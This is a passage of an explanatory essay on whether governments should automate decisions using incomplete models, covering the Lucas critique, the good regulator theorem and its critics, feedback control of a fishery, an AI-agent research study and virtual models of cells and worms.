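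Delay can lead to many injuries. Suppose a city's drivers have 1,000 injury crashes a year, and driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 100 of those crashes. If the cars cut injury crashes by 82 per cent, as Waymo found for its own, the 100 would fall to 18, so each year of delay would mean 82 more injury crashes. Nobody would hold an inquiry into them, because they would look like ordinary accidents.

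Waiting can also prevent harm. Suppose a city is considering whether to let a computer control all its traffic lights. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that this will save 1 million euros a year, and a 10 per cent chance that it will cost 10 million a year until the city notices and switches back. If noticing takes k years, the expected gain over 20 years, in millions of euros, is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 × k = 18 − k

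The city can instead wait five years for a model that will show for certain whether the system works, and install the system only if it does. The expected gain is then 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 million. Acting now is better if the city can detect and undo a mistake within four and a half years.

Mistakes in controlling traffic lights seem easy to detect, because angry drivers would complain within days. But if a city needs 20 years to discover that a land-use plan was a mistake, acting now has an expected loss of 2 million euros. The expected loss is even larger if the harm is permanent, as when a fish stock collapses and never recovers, because reversing the decision would not undo the harm.

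The calculation assumes that the better model arrives on time and gives the right answer, an assumption that favors waiting. People have been promising a complete simulated worm for much longer than five years, and if Landgrebe and Smith are right, no adequate model of a society will ever exist. A city that waits in vain gains nothing over the 20 years and must still control its traffic lights in the meantime.

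Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on the decision. The simpler-systems-first proposal sets one condition for all global decisions, which is hard to defend when some mistakes show up in a week and others in a generation. But the same reasoning does not support automating everything by a fixed date.

### When people adapt to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data reflect how people behaved under past policies. When a government changes its policy, people change their behaviour, so the old relationships may no longer hold. One of his examples was the link between inflation and unemployment. His objection applies to computers and to the economists who use them.

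Suppose that in some country

unemployment = 6 − (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. When prices rise faster than people expected, employers find that the wages they agreed to are cheap and hire more workers. For many years inflation has varied around 2 per cent, and people have expected 2 per cent. The government's records therefore fit a simpler equation perfectly:

unemployment = 8 − inflation

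The government gives this equation to a computer and tells it to cut unemployment to 3 per cent. The computer chooses inflation of 5 per cent, and unemployment falls to 3 per cent in the first year. But then people come to expect 5 per cent inflation and ask for higher wages. In the second year unemployment returns to 6 per cent, and inflation is still 5 per cent.

Correcting the equation doesn't solve the problem. The computer raises the constant from 8 to 11, so in the third year it sets inflation at 8 per cent. Unemployment falls to 3 per cent again, and a year later people expect 8 per cent inflation.

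| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The computer measures the results accurately and corrects its errors promptly, but inflation keeps rising because the model leaves out people's expectations. This is a serious problem for the claim that incomplete models are enough as long as someone corrects them, since corrections don't help if they adjust the wrong part of the model.

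Meadows raised a similar objection to models that economists fit to historical data. She wrote that such models can only project a system that keeps working as it did before, and so give misleading results for a new policy. She proposed including people's goals and motives in the model.

One of the few models she praised did this for heroin addiction in New York. It represented the drug market, the addicts and the pushers. In the model, cutting the supply of heroin could increase street crime, at least in the short term, because the price would go up and addicts would steal more to pay it. Pushers, who were mostly addicts too, would try to recruit new customers. A model fitted only to years when the supply was steady could not have predicted this.

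The same remedy works in the inflation example. If its model includes expectations, a computer can work out that no steady rate of inflation will keep unemployment at 3 per cent. The model needs only that extra variable and doesn't have to simulate anyone's brain. Lucas's objection therefore shows that leaving out one important reaction can be worse than leaving out many minor details. It doesn't show that a government needs a complete model of society, and it gives little support to the case for modelling worms first. But modellers of a real economy don't start with the correct equation, and economists may not agree on which reaction matters until after the policy has failed.

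Supporters of acting now can also reply that Lucas was criticising models that human advisers used, and that officials who rely on experience face the same difficulty, since their experience also comes from past policies. His objection therefore does not show that automated systems would do worse than people. But people can sometimes anticipate a reaction that has never appeared in the data by asking what they would do if they were the worker or the shopkeeper. How well an AI system fits past records does not show whether it is good at this too.

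Many decisions also resemble earlier ones. A city that adds a bus to a busy route has usually done something similar before, and its records include how passengers reacted. Lucas's argument is stronger when the policy is new, and stronger still when people can gain by anticipating it.

### Tasks without an answer key

Forecasts, such as weather predictions, are good training for a machine because everyone can eventually find out whether they were right. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Much of government is open-ended, since officials have to decide which problem to work on, what would count as evidence, and when to abandon a plan.

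Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this kind of judgment on scientific research. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an AI agent the central question, six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

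The agents did all the engineering without help, but both reviewers rejected their papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success.

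Some of the agents' behavior resembles that of the students who did worst as mayor of Lohhausen, who rarely checked whether their approach was working. Unlike the students, the agents can be compared with people who had already answered the same questions well enough to write high-quality papers. The people did better in this comparison, which is the one that supporters of acting on incomplete models ask for.

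Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a model from another company and saw nearly all the same failures, so one system's quirks are less likely to be the cause. However, developers have since released stronger models than the two tested, so the gap could be narrower by now. Three of the researchers who tested the agents also wrote the essay about the chasm, so the two works are not independent support for it.

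Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, thinks people confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. He argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on easy-to-check tasks carry over to them. He allows that a few abilities may be improving more slowly, including research taste, which is roughly what the agents lacked. The Metaculus results are a reason to take him seriously, because the bots went from clear defeat to a near-tie in about a year.

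But forecasting bots improved on questions that resolve within months. He thinks the standard training methods still work, though more slowly, on tasks that are harder to check. The results of a land-use plan arrive so late, and after so much else has changed, that planners may still disagree about whether it worked, and a computer would have as little to learn from as they do.

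## Does a controller need a model of what it controls?

The case for waiting depends on the premise that nobody can safely direct a system without an adequate model of it. The float in a cistern looks like a counterexample, because it regulates the water level without any apparent model. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and engineers have tried to work out when a controller needs a model, and what kind.

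### Enough responses to match the disturbances

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby began with the simpler requirement that a controller have enough different responses. Suppose a town's water tower normally fills as fast as the town empties it. On some days people use 10, 20 or 30 thousand litres more than usual. The operator has one reserve pump, which adds 20 thousand litres on any day it runs. The table shows the change in the tower's contents by evening, in thousands of litres.

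| Extra demand | Reserve pump off | Reserve pump on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +20 |
| 10 | −10 | +10 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 30 | −30 | −10 |

The operator does best by leaving the pump off when extra demand is 0 or 10 and running it when extra demand is 20 or 30. The change is then always 0 or −10. With only two responses, the operator can't reduce the four outcomes to fewer than two, because no number appears twice in the same column. A second, smaller pump that adds 10 thousand litres would allow four settings (neither pump, the small one, the large one, or both), enough to keep the contents constant every day.

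In general, if there are D kinds of disturbance and R responses, and no outcome repeats within a column, at least D/R different outcomes remain. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. He usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

The law follows from the arithmetic of the table, so no invention can overcome it. But a controller needs fewer responses if the system absorbs some disturbances by itself, as a tortoise's shell absorbs bites and blows. For example, 10 thousand litres makes little difference to a town with a large reservoir. The law also gives only the minimum number of responses, and an operator who has both pumps but no idea of the day's demand will still often choose the wrong setting.

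Ashby thought his law of requisite variety would be most useful for very large systems. People commonly described Hitler's control of Germany as total, but Ashby argued that his power to regulate the country was only that of one man, a claim he left to be tested later. A computer can handle far more variety than a dictator, which helps the case for automation, but not if its only output is one number for the whole country. Setting only a total catch works well enough for a fisheries department because the captains supply the missing responses themselves.

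None of this requires a model of the town. The operator could follow a card beside the switch that reads "on above 15", without knowing why people use more water on some days.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later made a much bigger claim with Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they argued that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system has to make a model of it, whether deliberately or not.

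In their set-up, S stands for the state of the system, R for the regulator's response and Z for the outcome. A fixed table, like the one for the water tower, gives the outcome of each response in each state. The states occur with known probabilities, and the regulator is a list of probabilities p(r|s), one for each response r in each state s. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

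H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping

h: S → R

In other words, it always makes the same response to the same state.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator uses two responses in the same state and that they lead to different outcomes. It could use the response whose outcome is already more common overall slightly more often, and the other slightly less. The outcomes would then be more uneven and their entropy lower, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a designer can keep one and discard the rest.

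If the four kinds of day at the water tower are equally common, the operator's best policy gives an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose the operator instead tosses a coin whenever extra demand is 10. On those days the contents sometimes fall by 10 and sometimes rise by 10, and the entropy goes up to about 1.4 bits.

Conant and Ashby counted the mapping as a model because it makes the regulator's actions a translated version of the system's. They concluded that someone designing an airport traffic controller could begin by building a model without fearing that the work would be wasted, and that a brain that regulates its owner's survival efficiently must learn by forming models of its surroundings. They conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, but called all of those "unnecessarily complex".

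### Why critics say it proves less than its title

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the theorem's original paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a mathematics paper. Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about it. A mapping from states to responses need not involve this. The card beside the pump switch is such a mapping, so by the theorem's standard it is a model of the town, although it contains nothing about households or the weather. Even a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model.

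The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the exact state of the system. Wentworth fairly easily extended it to regulators that have only readings to go on. The simplest optimal one behaves as if it first worked out the probability of each state from the readings and then acted on those probabilities alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) covers similar cases, including some where the outcome depends partly on chance. But a regulator could behave this way without working out any probabilities, just as a schoolchild who can't do sums can pass a test by memorising the answers, as long as the questions don't change.

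Another problem with using entropy is that a constant outcome counts as perfect regulation even when it is bad. If every fish in a fishery has died, the stock is the same every year, so H(Z) is zero. Conant and Ashby defined a set of good outcomes earlier in their paper, but their theorem doesn't use it.

Control engineers have a narrower result, the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes as the rigorous statement in this area. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them.

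Suppose, for example, that the cistern's valve lets in 2 litres a minute for each centimetre the water is below its mark, and somebody leaves a tap running at 6 litres a minute. The water settles 3 centimetres below the mark, where the inflow matches the outflow. To return the water to the mark, the controller needs a part that holds the valve open by a fixed amount even when the error is zero, which is in effect a model of a constant leak. To cancel a demand that rises and falls every day, it needs a part that rises and falls every day too. Both parts are models of the disturbance, and they can be very small. An owner who doesn't mind the water staying 3 centimetres low can do without them.

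### Controllers that must contain a model

Wentworth also found conditions under which a regulator must store a model. Suppose a water department measures the mountain snow in spring, but doesn't learn until summer which decision it will face. It may have to decide whether to ban watering, whether to sell water to a neighbouring city, or whether to close a dam for repairs. If the ban were the only possible decision, the department could just record "probably enough" or "probably not enough". But while it might go without a ban at either a 10 or a 20 per cent chance of drought, it might close the dam only at 10 per cent. Since any of these decisions may arise, the department has to remember the probability of drought.

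His theorem has four conditions. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, its information arrives at different times, and it stores as little as it can. Finally, for any two different sets of beliefs about the system, some later situation must exist in which they call for different actions. If X is the early information and M is what the regulator stores, M then has to correspond exactly to

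P(S | X)

which is the probability that a perfect statistician would give to each state after seeing X.

No government department makes the best possible decisions, so the theorem applies only loosely to real departments. It also implies only a limited kind of model, a record of how likely each state is, whose parts need not correspond to snowfields, rivers or pipes.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, assume much less. Their regulator doesn't have to be optimal or see the whole of its surroundings. It only has to keep things within an acceptable range indefinitely, given a suitable start. The regulator and its surroundings change in steps by fixed rules, with no element of chance. The regulator is good if there is a set R of joint states, all of them acceptable, that the pair never leaves once it is inside. An observer can then attribute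 a belief to each internal state x of the regulator:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

When the regulator is in state x, the observer treats it as believing that the surroundings are in one of the states y that can accompany x. The theorem guarantees that these beliefs change consistently as new readings arrive. For example, an observer could interpret a shut valve in a cistern as a belief that the tank is nearly full.

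Every good regulator has a model in this sense, and so does an object as simple as a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer attributes a single, unchanging belief to it. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues count both as having models because they consider a model partly an interpretation that the observer chooses. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always build a model first.

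A much more substantial model follows if the controller has to achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that receive a goal made up of as many as n steps. They assumed that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can watch how the agent chooses can then estimate the probability P that a given action, in a given state, leads to another given state. The error is at most

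√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.37 for goals of 5 steps, so an observer learns very little. It falls to about 0.11 for 51 steps and 0.03 for 501.

The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the agent operates a pump that starts on 70 per cent of attempts. Its goal is to try the pump 100 times and get either "at most k starts" or "more than k starts". Its first action commits it to one of the two. A capable agent chooses "more than k" if k is 50 and "at most k" if k is 90. By varying k, an experimenter finds that the choice switches near 70 and can infer the probability from that, even if the agent has never represented it as a number.

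Richens and his colleagues also tested the method on a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. Accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

By contrast, an agent can be optimal at every goal it must reach on the next step even when the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses this to explain why the 1970 theorem is weak: a constant response may be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when a task requires several coordinated steps.

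The theorem about general agents also makes strong assumptions: that the agent sees its whole environment, that the probabilities governing that environment never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. In a country, laws and habits change, and no series of actions can undo the extinction of a species. Later work relaxes only some of these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings.

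Nayebi requires an agent to perform well only on average. If the agent's tasks depend on the difference between histories that lead to different futures, its success shows that its memory distinguishes between them. Nayebi is more cautious about hidden mechanisms, because different mechanisms can produce the same observations, so the agent's success doesn't show which one is real.

The model inside a general agent meets the tests of an adequate model fairly well, because it predicts the effects of the agent's own interventions. Its parts may still not correspond to real parts, since it can leave open which of two simultaneous changes causes the other, as Richens and colleagues note. This may not matter for many purposes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) holds that a model need capture only the properties of the world that bear on its purpose.

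This is the best support in the mathematics for delaying automation. A computer that could carry out any long-term plan a cabinet gave it would need a predictive model of the country in some form. Richens and colleagues think nobody can guarantee success at long tasks where learning such a model is infeasible. But the computer might learn its model from data about the country, even if nobody had simulated a living organism such as a worm. The theorem also doesn't cover a controller with one narrow job, such as keeping a fish stock alive.

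### A fishery with the wrong growth rate

A small calculation shows how much such a controller has to know. Suppose a bay can support at most 1,000 tonnes of fish. If N is the stock in tonnes, its natural growth in a year is

growth = r × N × (1 − N/1,000)

This is called logistic growth. A small stock grows little because few fish are breeding, and a full one stops growing because food runs out. Growth is greatest at 500 tonnes, where it equals 250r.

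The manager believes that r is 0.5, which would make the largest sustainable catch 125 tonnes a year, but r is actually 0.4, which makes it 100. The stock begins at 500 tonnes. The manager could set a fixed quota of 125 tonnes, or measure the stock every year and let the boats take 25 per cent of it. Both policies come from the same mistaken belief, and both allow 125 tonnes in the first year.

| Years from the start | Stock with a fixed quota of 125 tonnes | Stock with a catch of 25 per cent |
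|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 424 | 441 |
| 6 | 335 | 413 |
| 9 | 210 | 397 |
| 11 | 77 | 391 |

With the fixed quota, the stock loses 25 tonnes in the first year and more in each year after that, since a smaller stock also grows less. After 11 years there are too few fish left to fill another quota. With the percentage rule, the catch falls along with the stock until it equals the growth:

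0.25N = 0.4N × (1 − N/1,000)

The solution is 375 tonnes, with a catch of about 94 tonnes a year. By making the mistake, the manager loses about 6 per cent of the best possible catch instead of the whole fishery. The manager doesn't need to know the bay's capacity either, because the rule doesn't use it.

A fixed quota would be unsafe even if the manager knew the correct growth rate. Suppose the manager knows that r is 0.4 and sets a quota of exactly 100 tonnes, and then a bad winter reduces the stock from 500 tonnes to 450. Growth is now 99 tonnes a year, one tonne less than the catch. The gap widens every year, and the fish are gone within half a century. In this example, using feedback with a mistaken model of growth works better than using a perfect model without feedback.

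The percentage rule can fail too. If the boats take a fraction f of the stock each year, the stock settles at

N = 1,000 × (1 − f/r)

which is above zero only if f is smaller than r. With a true growth rate of 0.2, a catch of 25 per cent would shrink the stock by at least 5 per cent every year until nothing was left.

Overestimating the stock has the same effect as a rule that takes a larger share. If the manager overestimates it by 70 per cent, a quarter of the estimate is 42.5 per cent of the actual stock, which is more than the fish can replace at any stock size. Managers badly overestimated the cod off Newfoundland before that stock collapsed. An overestimate of 30 per cent would not destroy the stock in the bay, but would hold it down to about 188 tonnes, with a yearly catch of 61 tonnes. If the manager underestimated the stock by a fifth, that mistake would cancel the one in the rule,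 and the boats would take the ideal 100 tonnes.

Let b be the estimated stock divided by the true stock. The fishery survives if

f × b < r

A fixed quota requires the manager to know the growth rate and the capacity, and to rely on there being no bad winters. With feedback, the manager has to be sure only that this inequality holds. That requires much less knowledge, but some of it has to come from outside the feedback loop. If annual surveys always count 70 per cent too many fish, the manager can't detect the error from the surveys alone. They will show the stock declining, but it also declines under the rule that works, from 500 tonnes to 375, so the manager has to judge whether the decline is harmless. One way to find out is to change the catch deliberately and watch what happens, which ecologists call adaptive management.

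The inequality also depends on the shape of the growth curve. Some animals breed poorly when few of them are left. For these animals, a fraction that is safe according to this equation could wipe out a stock that a bad year had already reduced.

### When the measurements are late

So far the manager has known this year's stock. Suppose instead that surveys take time, so the boats are allowed to catch 25 per cent of an out-of-date stock figure. If the figure is one year old, little changes, and the stock still settles at 375 tonnes.

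When quotas are set from five-year-old figures, the boats at first keep taking catches that suited an earlier, larger stock, and the stock drops to 147 tonnes by year 17. Catches then shrink to match those bad years while the fish recover, so the stock overshoots to 550 tonnes in year 32. By then the quotas are rising again, and they keep rising after the stock has started to fall. In year 49 about 4 tonnes are left, and the next quota is ten times that.

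Every survey in this example is accurate, and the percentage works well with current figures. The manager fails much like the players in Sterman's beer game, who kept correcting a shortage because their earlier corrections had not yet taken effect.

A gentler rule works better. If the boats take 10 per cent of the five-year-old figure, the stock settles at 750 tonnes and the catch at 75 tonnes a year, a fifth less than the 25 per cent rule yields with current figures. With current figures, the stock would also survive the gentler rule at any growth rate above 0.1, or with estimates nearly four times too high. A manager who knows less can therefore protect the stock by accepting a smaller catch. This works only if the goal allows a smaller catch, and fishermen with loans to repay may not agree that it does.

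### How much ignorance feedback can handle

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, put the question for a whole class of systems rather than one fishery. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, later surveyed the answers. In one case the system follows

next y = f(y) + u + noise

Here y is the measured state, u is the controller's action, and the noise stays within some limit. The controller doesn't know the function f and can rely only on a number L that limits how much f magnifies differences between states. If two states differ by some amount and the controller takes the same action in both, the next states will differ by at most L times that amount, plus a constant.

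Feedback can keep every such system within bounds if L is less than 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. The controller starts out knowing nothing else about f and learns by looking up the most similar state it has already met and what followed. At or above that limit, every possible control rule fails for some permitted function, so better software would not help. The limit is lower for systems with longer memories. If the next state depends on the last two states instead of one, no rule can guarantee stability once L reaches about 1.8.

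These guarantees are for the worst case. A particular system with a higher L may be easy to control, especially if somebody knows more about it. One way to measure a model's value is by the functions it rules out that would otherwise make the controller fail.

Guo gives a similar result for the time between measurements. Suppose a system changes continuously, and the controller measures it every h years and holds its action constant in between. L now limits how fast the system can run away. If L × h is less than about 1.39, some rule will keep the system stable. If it is more than 7.53, no rule can guarantee stability. The survey does not settle what happens for values in between. With L equal to 2 a year, a measurement every eight months is enough, but one every four years is not.

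The premise behind waiting is therefore too strong as stated. A controller with a fixed, narrow goal needs some assurance about how fast the system can go wrong, how large measurement errors can be, and how late the results will arrive, but it doesn't need a model that passes all three tests. Marine biologists can often estimate these limits for a fish stock, though not always well. An engineer can look up most of them for the pumps in a waterworks.

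For a new tax or a land-use plan, such figures may be unavailable, and they can change once the policy starts. In the bridge example, daily corrections stopped working once drivers came to trust the forecast. To set a safe rule, the city would have needed an upper limit on how strongly drivers might react, and it could not have worked that out from the days when they reacted mildly.

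## How well computers model cells, worms, flies and ecosystems

To direct a society through many kinds of long-term plan, a computer would need a predictive model of that society. Biologists have built models of a bacterium, human cells, a worm, a fly and whole ecosystems. An adequate model must reproduce past behaviour, predict the effects of new interventions and have realistic parts. Most of these models meet one or two of those requirements, and they rarely meet the same ones.

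### A bacterium with 493 genes

JCVI-syn3A, a "minimal" bacterium, exists only in laboratories. Biologists made its ancestor by putting a synthetic genome into a living *Mycoplasma* cell, then cut that genome roughly in half. According to *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, 493 genes and 543,000 pairs of DNA letters remain. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

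Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the bacterium's whole life cycle, from a newborn cell to two daughters. They combined several kinds of calculation because no single kind suits every part of a cell. The program divides the inside of the cell into small cubes. Molecules hop at random between neighbouring cubes, and those that meet may react, with a probability based on the reaction's speed in real cells. The chromosome is modelled as a flexible chain that moves under constant random pushes. In the earlier chromosome model, the chain has about 54,000 beads, each representing 10 pairs of DNA letters. Other equations track metabolism, which turns nutrients into building materials.

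These parts affect one another as the simulation runs. If the metabolism makes too few building blocks for DNA, the cell copies its chromosome more slowly. The cell grows by adding fats and proteins to its membrane. Because reactions happen by chance, no two simulated cells are alike, and two daughters of the same cell can inherit different amounts of a protein.

Simulating the copying of the chromosome nearly doubled the running time at first, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. A graduate student solved this by running the chromosome on one graphics processor and everything else on a second. The program then took six days to simulate a 105-minute life cycle, about 80 times as long as the real cell takes. The team's 50 simulations took 15,000 processor hours, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's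 *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026).

On average, the simulated cells completed the cell cycle in a time within two minutes of that of real cells, an error of about 2 per cent. The model also reproduces how long the cell's RNA messages survive, how many ribosomes (the machines that build proteins) it has, and how far it has copied its DNA. This is an excellent match to past behaviour for something so complicated.

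However, the team used some of those measurements to build the model rather than saving them all to test it. They used fluorescence images of real cells to constrain how the simulated cell grows. Laboratory work also showed that the cell divides symmetrically, and they used this both to guide the simulation and to check it. They alternated between simulation and experiment for years, which is a sensible way to build a model. But the match in timing would be stronger evidence if they had predicted it without having seen how real cells grow.

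Researchers can test how well a model of this bacterium predicts interventions by disabling the bacterium's genes one at a time. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* describes such a test of an earlier model, which covered only metabolism. The model's predictions of which genes the cell needs to survive had a correlation of 0.59 with the results of experiments that disrupted genes in living cells. On this measure, perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores 0. It is stricter than the percentage of correct predictions. If a cell needs 80 of its 100 genes, a program that calls every gene essential is right 80% of the time but scores 0. A program that mislabelled six or seven of the essential genes and as many of the nonessential ones would score about 0.6.

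The same work identified 30 genes that the cell cannot live without but whose function was unclear. A modeller can include such a gene and the protein it makes, but has to guess what the protein does. The new simulation omits some interactions between molecules, and it averages their motion instead of following every atom. Even so, its parts correspond to real ones more closely than those of any other model in this section, because a molecule in the program represents a molecule in the cell.

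### Learning from millions of human cells

Nobody can yet write down the reactions of a human cell in the same way. Most teams that build "virtual cells" rely on machine learning. They train a program on measurements of which genes are active in millions of cells, including cells in which experimenters have turned a gene up or down. The program's purpose is to predict the effects of other interventions.

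In 2025 *Nature Methods* published a comparison of seven of these models, five of them large "foundation models" trained on a wide range of cells. The models had to predict what happens when experimenters turn up two genes at once. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) reports that all seven had larger errors than a rule that just adds the two genes' separate effects. If turning up one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units, and turning up another raises it by 3, the rule predicts a rise of 5. None of the models beat a prediction of no change either.

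Critics replied that the comparison used miscalibrated measures of error. Suppose, for illustration, that an intervention changes 30 of 1,000 genes by 2 units each and leaves the rest alone. A program that predicts no change has a total error of 60. A second program predicts those 30 changes exactly but also predicts a change of 0.1 units for each of the other 970 genes, so its total error is 97. The second program scores worse, although a biologist would learn far more from it.

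The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, had similar trouble with its first Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every model did worse than a naive baseline on average error, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. One of those rewarded teams for making the effects of different interventions easy to tell apart, and a team could raise its score by making all its predicted changes larger. The newsletter gmdbioinformatics, in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reported that random data, after some transformations, sometimes outscored the top models. The scores therefore couldn't prove whether a model was useful or had learned any biology.

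Arc used six measures the next year and set a harder task. For unfamiliar kinds of cell, teams saw only what the cells look like when left alone, and had to predict what would happen when experimenters turned down particular genes (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). A government is in a similar position when it considers a policy that other countries have tried but it has not.

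Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that it had won Arc's virtual cell competition, and credited its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of measurements. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the results. Illumina scored 0.44. Two independent researchers came second with 0.33, using 222 public data sets and no ready-made foundation model. The company Xaira came third, also with 0.33, although it had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells.

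The top five teams all started from real experiments on other kinds of cell and adjusted the results. Public data from two other kinds of cell covered 298 of the 300 genes in the test. Adjusting the results was the difficult part. In real experiments, the effects of turning down the same gene in different kinds of cell had a similarity of 0.55. The ten best models in the practice round predicted similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so they underestimated how much the effects differ between kinds of cell.

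The models also predicted far too many effects. Turning down one gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others significantly, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 changes. Even if those included every real change, more than nine in ten predictions were wrong. Scores fell noticeably for a line of brain-cancer cells in which one intervention typically changed about 100 genes. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the award event that the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement in another kind of cell.

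Google DeepMind released a stronger model, CellGemma, on 1 December. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained on 564 million cells, with each gene as a "word". It learns how the response to an intervention differs from the average response, so it does not have to relearn what most interventions have in common. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so the paper measures success as a share of the signal that any model could recover. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent, while a baseline that always predicts the average response recovered 33 per cent. The best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31 per cent.

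The team then applied CellGemma to thyroid cancer. Some engineered immune cells recognise this cancer by a protein called GPNMB, but many tumours display too little of it. The team used the model to screen 15,000 compounds. Laboratory tests of compounds new to the model found some that made cancer cells display more GPNMB and helped immune cells kill them, though the effects varied between cancer cell lines.

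This is a real success at predicting new interventions, and it is no longer true in general that such models can't beat simple baselines. But a model is useful in a search for drugs if only a few of its best suggestions work, because the laboratory discards the rest. A computer that directs something, by contrast, has to be right about the action it takes.

The parts of these models also don't correspond to parts of a cell. CellGemma has words for genes, but the numbers that link them don't represent particular reactions. Its success also didn't depend on the simulated bacterium, so research on cells has not followed the proposed simpler-systems-first order.

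### Why 302 neurons are still too many

Sydney Brenner's colleague John White published a nearly complete map of the worm's neural connections in 1986. If wiring were enough to predict behaviour, somebody would probably have simulated the worm's brain in the 1990s. According to the essay in Asterisk, by a researcher who is trying to build such a simulation, the map shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is, how much stimulation a neuron needs before it responds, or how either changes when the worm learns.

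Suppose a touch-sensitive neuron connects to two others, one that makes the worm crawl forwards and one that makes it crawl backwards. If touch excites the backward neuron and inhibits the forward one, the worm retreats when poked. If it does the opposite, the worm advances, even though the wiring is the same. With 20 connections that could each excite or inhibit, there are about a million (2²⁰) possible circuits. Biologists can often use the chemicals that neurons release to work out which connections excite, but they still have to measure how strong each connection is.

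For a long time, researchers had no practical way to do that. Electron microscopes can show connections only in slices of dead tissue. Researchers had to place an electrode by hand on each living neuron to measure its electrical properties, and they could measure about three at once. White's map also combined parts of five worms, and the same neuron can differ from one animal to the next.

In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University used machine learning to fill in the missing measurements with values that made a simulated worm respond to a poke on the head as a real worm does. The simulated worm did little else, and nobody knew whether the values resembled those in a living worm.

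David Dalrymple, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later an AI safety researcher, tried to get the measurements through a project called Nemaload. He planned to use optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to disturb living worms' brains many thousands of times and record what happened. In 2011 he wrote that it would be extremely surprising if the problem was still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012. OpenWorm, which relied mostly on data from dead worms, still exists but made little progress towards a realistic brain over the following decade, again for lack of data.

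The tools have improved since then, and biologists can now make neurons glow when they are active and film many of them together. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, estimate that researchers have individually recorded about half of the worm's neurons. Recordings of the zebrafish larva cover about 80 per cent of its brain, although it has more than 300 times as many neurons as the worm.

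In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton did something close to what Dalrymple had planned. They activated neurons in living worms with light and watched how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs, about a quarter of the possible pairs. The signals did not travel as models based on the wiring predicted, partly because worm neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no connection with.

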